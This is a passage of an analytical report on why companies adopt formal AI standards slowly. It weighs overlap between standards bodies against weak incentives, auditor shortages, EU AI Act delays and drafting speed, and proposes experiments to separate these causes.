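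Even standards with similar names often serve different purposes. ITU groups AI standards by purpose, and its groups include running an organisation (ISO/IEC 42001), assessing a system (ISO/IEC 42005) and checking the auditors (ISO/IEC 42006). The maker of the CV program needs 42001, may want 42005 for its impact assessment, and can leave 42006 to its certifier.

Casovan agrees that the documents serve different purposes, but finds it hard to work out how they fit together. Casovan thinks the most important missing piece is a shared classification of AI uses, which would let a company look up "hiring" and see which standards apply. This would remove much of the confusion without changing the number of documents.

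Laptops are good evidence that a large number of standards need not prevent adoption. Schiff cites a 2010 study that identified more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop. But the comparison makes AI standards look easier to adopt than they are, because a laptop that didn't follow the Wi-Fi standard couldn't connect to Wi-Fi networks. Roberts and Ziosi argue that companies adopt standards of this kind with little encouragement, whereas standards that protect other people from harm usually need pressure from the law, from buyers or from concern for reputation. This suggests that a standard's purpose affects adoption more than the number of standards does.

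Schiff advises companies to stop looking for the perfect standard and start with a general framework that is good enough. They can then add documents for their sector, followed by practical tools. The Coalition for Health AI is doing this for American healthcare. It mapped its guidance to NIST's framework and is adding tools such as a template for describing a model, so that a hospital has one sequence of standards and tools to follow.

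Rival efforts can also improve one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* says that the variety of risk practices in advanced AI encourages experiments but makes developers hard to compare. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers' own safety frameworks with international risk standards and identifies opportunities for "mutual reinforcement".

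The internet is the best historical example of competition between standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi recount that traditional bodies such as ISO tried to write its standards but had little success, because newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force had more support. If ISO had been the only body allowed to try, companies might have had to wait for standards that few of them wanted. But anyone who invested in the losing standards presumably had to start again.

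Something similar happened on a smaller scale with generative AI. NIST's profile gave companies guidance while SC 42 was still drafting its own specification on the same risks.

### Other reasons for low adoption

Roberts and Ziosi treat overlap as part of a wider problem: companies have little incentive to adopt AI standards. Most AI standards are voluntary, but voluntary standards can still spread widely, as ISO 9001 has with 1.6 million certificates. In some industries, a few large buyers can spread a standard by requiring their suppliers to be certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt this will work as well for AI, because companies in every sector use the same models and no group of buyers has enough power over the developers.

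The Chamber says that many organisations struggle with AI standards because they lack awareness, technical expertise or regulatory clarity. Fewer documents might help with clarity, but organisations without technical expertise would still need to learn how to test a neural network.

Paywalls are probably a minor cause of slow adoption. ISO 9001 is widely used even though it also costs money, and the price of a standard is usually small compared with the cost of staff time and an audit.

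A shortage of auditors is a more plausible explanation for slow adoption. The rules for certifiers came out only in July 2025, and national accreditation bodies have approved certifiers slowly. Canada announced its first in September 2025 (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). The German certifier DQS obtained American accreditation in February 2026 (DQS, 2026), and BSI followed in March. By September 2026 the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certifiers (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

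These delays must have held down the number of certificates at the end of 2025, but AWS had found an accredited certifier more than a year earlier. Certifiers also have little reason to pay for accreditation until they expect customers, so the shortage may partly result from low demand. In November 2025, BSI complained that the AI certification market was becoming "crowded". A lack of auditors also cannot explain why companies ignore guidance that needs no audit.

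Weak measurement methods may slow adoption more than the number of standards does, because they give buyers less reason to ask for a standard. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after the audit, since developers keep changing the model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate avoids that problem by certifying the organisation instead, but it doesn't show that a hiring program treats women fairly. An employer who knows this may reasonably not ask for one, and the program's maker then has no contract to gain by adopting the standard early.

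### Why legislators postponed the AI Act's duties

The European Union's regulation is the most official statement that problems with standards have raised companies' costs. Recital 2, in the introductory text that gives the legislators' reasons, says that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected because of delays in preparing the standards and in setting up the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems. Recital 40 gives similar reasons for moving the date for hiring tools to December 2027, and adds that other guidance and the Commission's substitutes for standards were also late.

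Neither recital mentions the number of standards bodies. Legislators complained that documents were missing, not that there were too many. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, and a text from IEEE or NIST could not have created a presumption of conformity instead. The delay in setting up national authorities is a separate problem.

Fragmentation could still have caused some of the delay, since SC 42 and JTC 21 share some experts and JTC 21 wrote its own texts on subjects SC 42 had already covered. But JTC 21 wrote those texts mainly because of the Commission's legal conditions, which would have applied even if IEEE, OMG and ACT-IAC had published nothing on AI.

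The subject matter seems a more likely cause of slow adoption than the number of standards. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, used documents, conferences and ten research interviews to study how the Commission keeps control of rules it has asked others to write. They found that the Commission had intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, including by joining working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. A committee is unlikely to work quickly when it has to turn "freedom from discrimination" into technical requirements while Commission officials comment.

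Efforts to include more people can make standards more representative, but they can also slow a committee down. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers who joined late and reopened questions the others had nearly settled.

Elsewhere, the regulation deals with duplication between laws. For example, a company that makes an AI medical device has to comply with both the AI Act and the rules for medical devices. In Recital 21, the legislators ask for new standards that combine such requirements so that companies don't have to repeat tests and paperwork, though this would also add to the number of standards.

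Recitals give reasons for a political decision and don't measure anything. Industry groups such as Bitkom had asked for a delay, and late standards were a convenient argument for one. Still, the standards' lateness is well documented, so the recitals are decent evidence that it raised costs, though they offer almost no evidence about fragmentation.

### Agents and the speed of drafting

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project approval to publication, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the 26th month. The standard still applied after that release because it is a process standard and doesn't depend on any particular technology.

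A detailed standard for agents would be harder to keep up to date. If developers replaced the model behind an agent every six months, a 36-month project would span six models. For example, a committee might start work when a recruiter's agent can rank CVs and email applicants, and write a good fairness test for the shortlist. By publication, the agent may also be negotiating salaries, and it could offer women less than men and still pass because the test covers only the shortlist.

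Having fewer standards bodies would not obviously help. Schiff attributes the slow pace to the work of getting companies, governments, academics and campaigners to agree, and a single merged body would have to satisfy all these groups at once. Too much choice also cannot explain the low use of formal standards for agents, because hardly any exist.

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal standards bodies cover settled matters, such as management processes, while government AI institutes and industry groups write detailed test methods and revise them often. Schiff suggests publishing interim versions of standards every 6 or 12 months. Both ideas would increase the number of documents or versions, so anyone who thinks that number is the main obstacle to adoption should oppose them. If they worked, though, a company could follow one stable standard and look up the current test when it needed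 one.

A buyer would have to check which version of the test a supplier had passed, and a standard written quickly by a few companies would be less reliable because it would get less scrutiny. Roberts and Ziosi see the same risk in ISO's existing fast-track procedures, which they consider still too slow for AI.

### How to separate the causes

Fairly good evidence shows that few organisations use formal AI standards, although much of it comes from one set of interviews. The evidence that overlap between standards contributes to low adoption is weaker, because it consists of experts' opinions and none of these studies measured the size of the effect. Weak incentives look like the larger cause, because they can explain low adoption even where a company has only one sensible document to choose, and the experts who complained about overlap also complained about incentives.

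An experiment could test whether the number of standards slows their adoption. Researchers could randomly assign 600 small companies that sell AI tools to four equal groups. Two groups would receive the full catalogue of standards, and the other two would receive a single recommended route through it. In each pair, a large buyer would tell one group that it wants evidence of testing. After 18 months, inspectors who didn't know which group each company was in would check what it had done.

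| Companies that adopted a standard | No buyer asks | A buyer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue | 5% | 25% |
| One recommended route | 7% | 40% |

These results would suggest that demand matters more than simplicity, but that simplicity helps a good deal once there is demand. Groups of 150 companies would be just large enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 40%. Detecting a difference between 5% and 7% would take about 2,200 companies in each group, so a small study could easily miss a minor effect of fragmentation.

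The AI Act will also provide a natural experiment. Its duties begin to apply to hiring tools in December 2027 and to AI in medical devices eight months later. During those months, makers of both can choose from the same general AI standards, but only the makers of hiring tools are under the new legal duty. Researchers could measure adoption in both groups before December 2027 and again the following summer:

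effect of the duty = change among hiring tools − change among medical devices

If adoption jumped only among hiring tools, the number of standards could not be the reason, because it would have been the same for both groups. The comparison would be imperfect because makers of medical devices already run regulated quality systems, and many will start preparing well before their own deadline, which would make the effect of the duty look smaller than it is.
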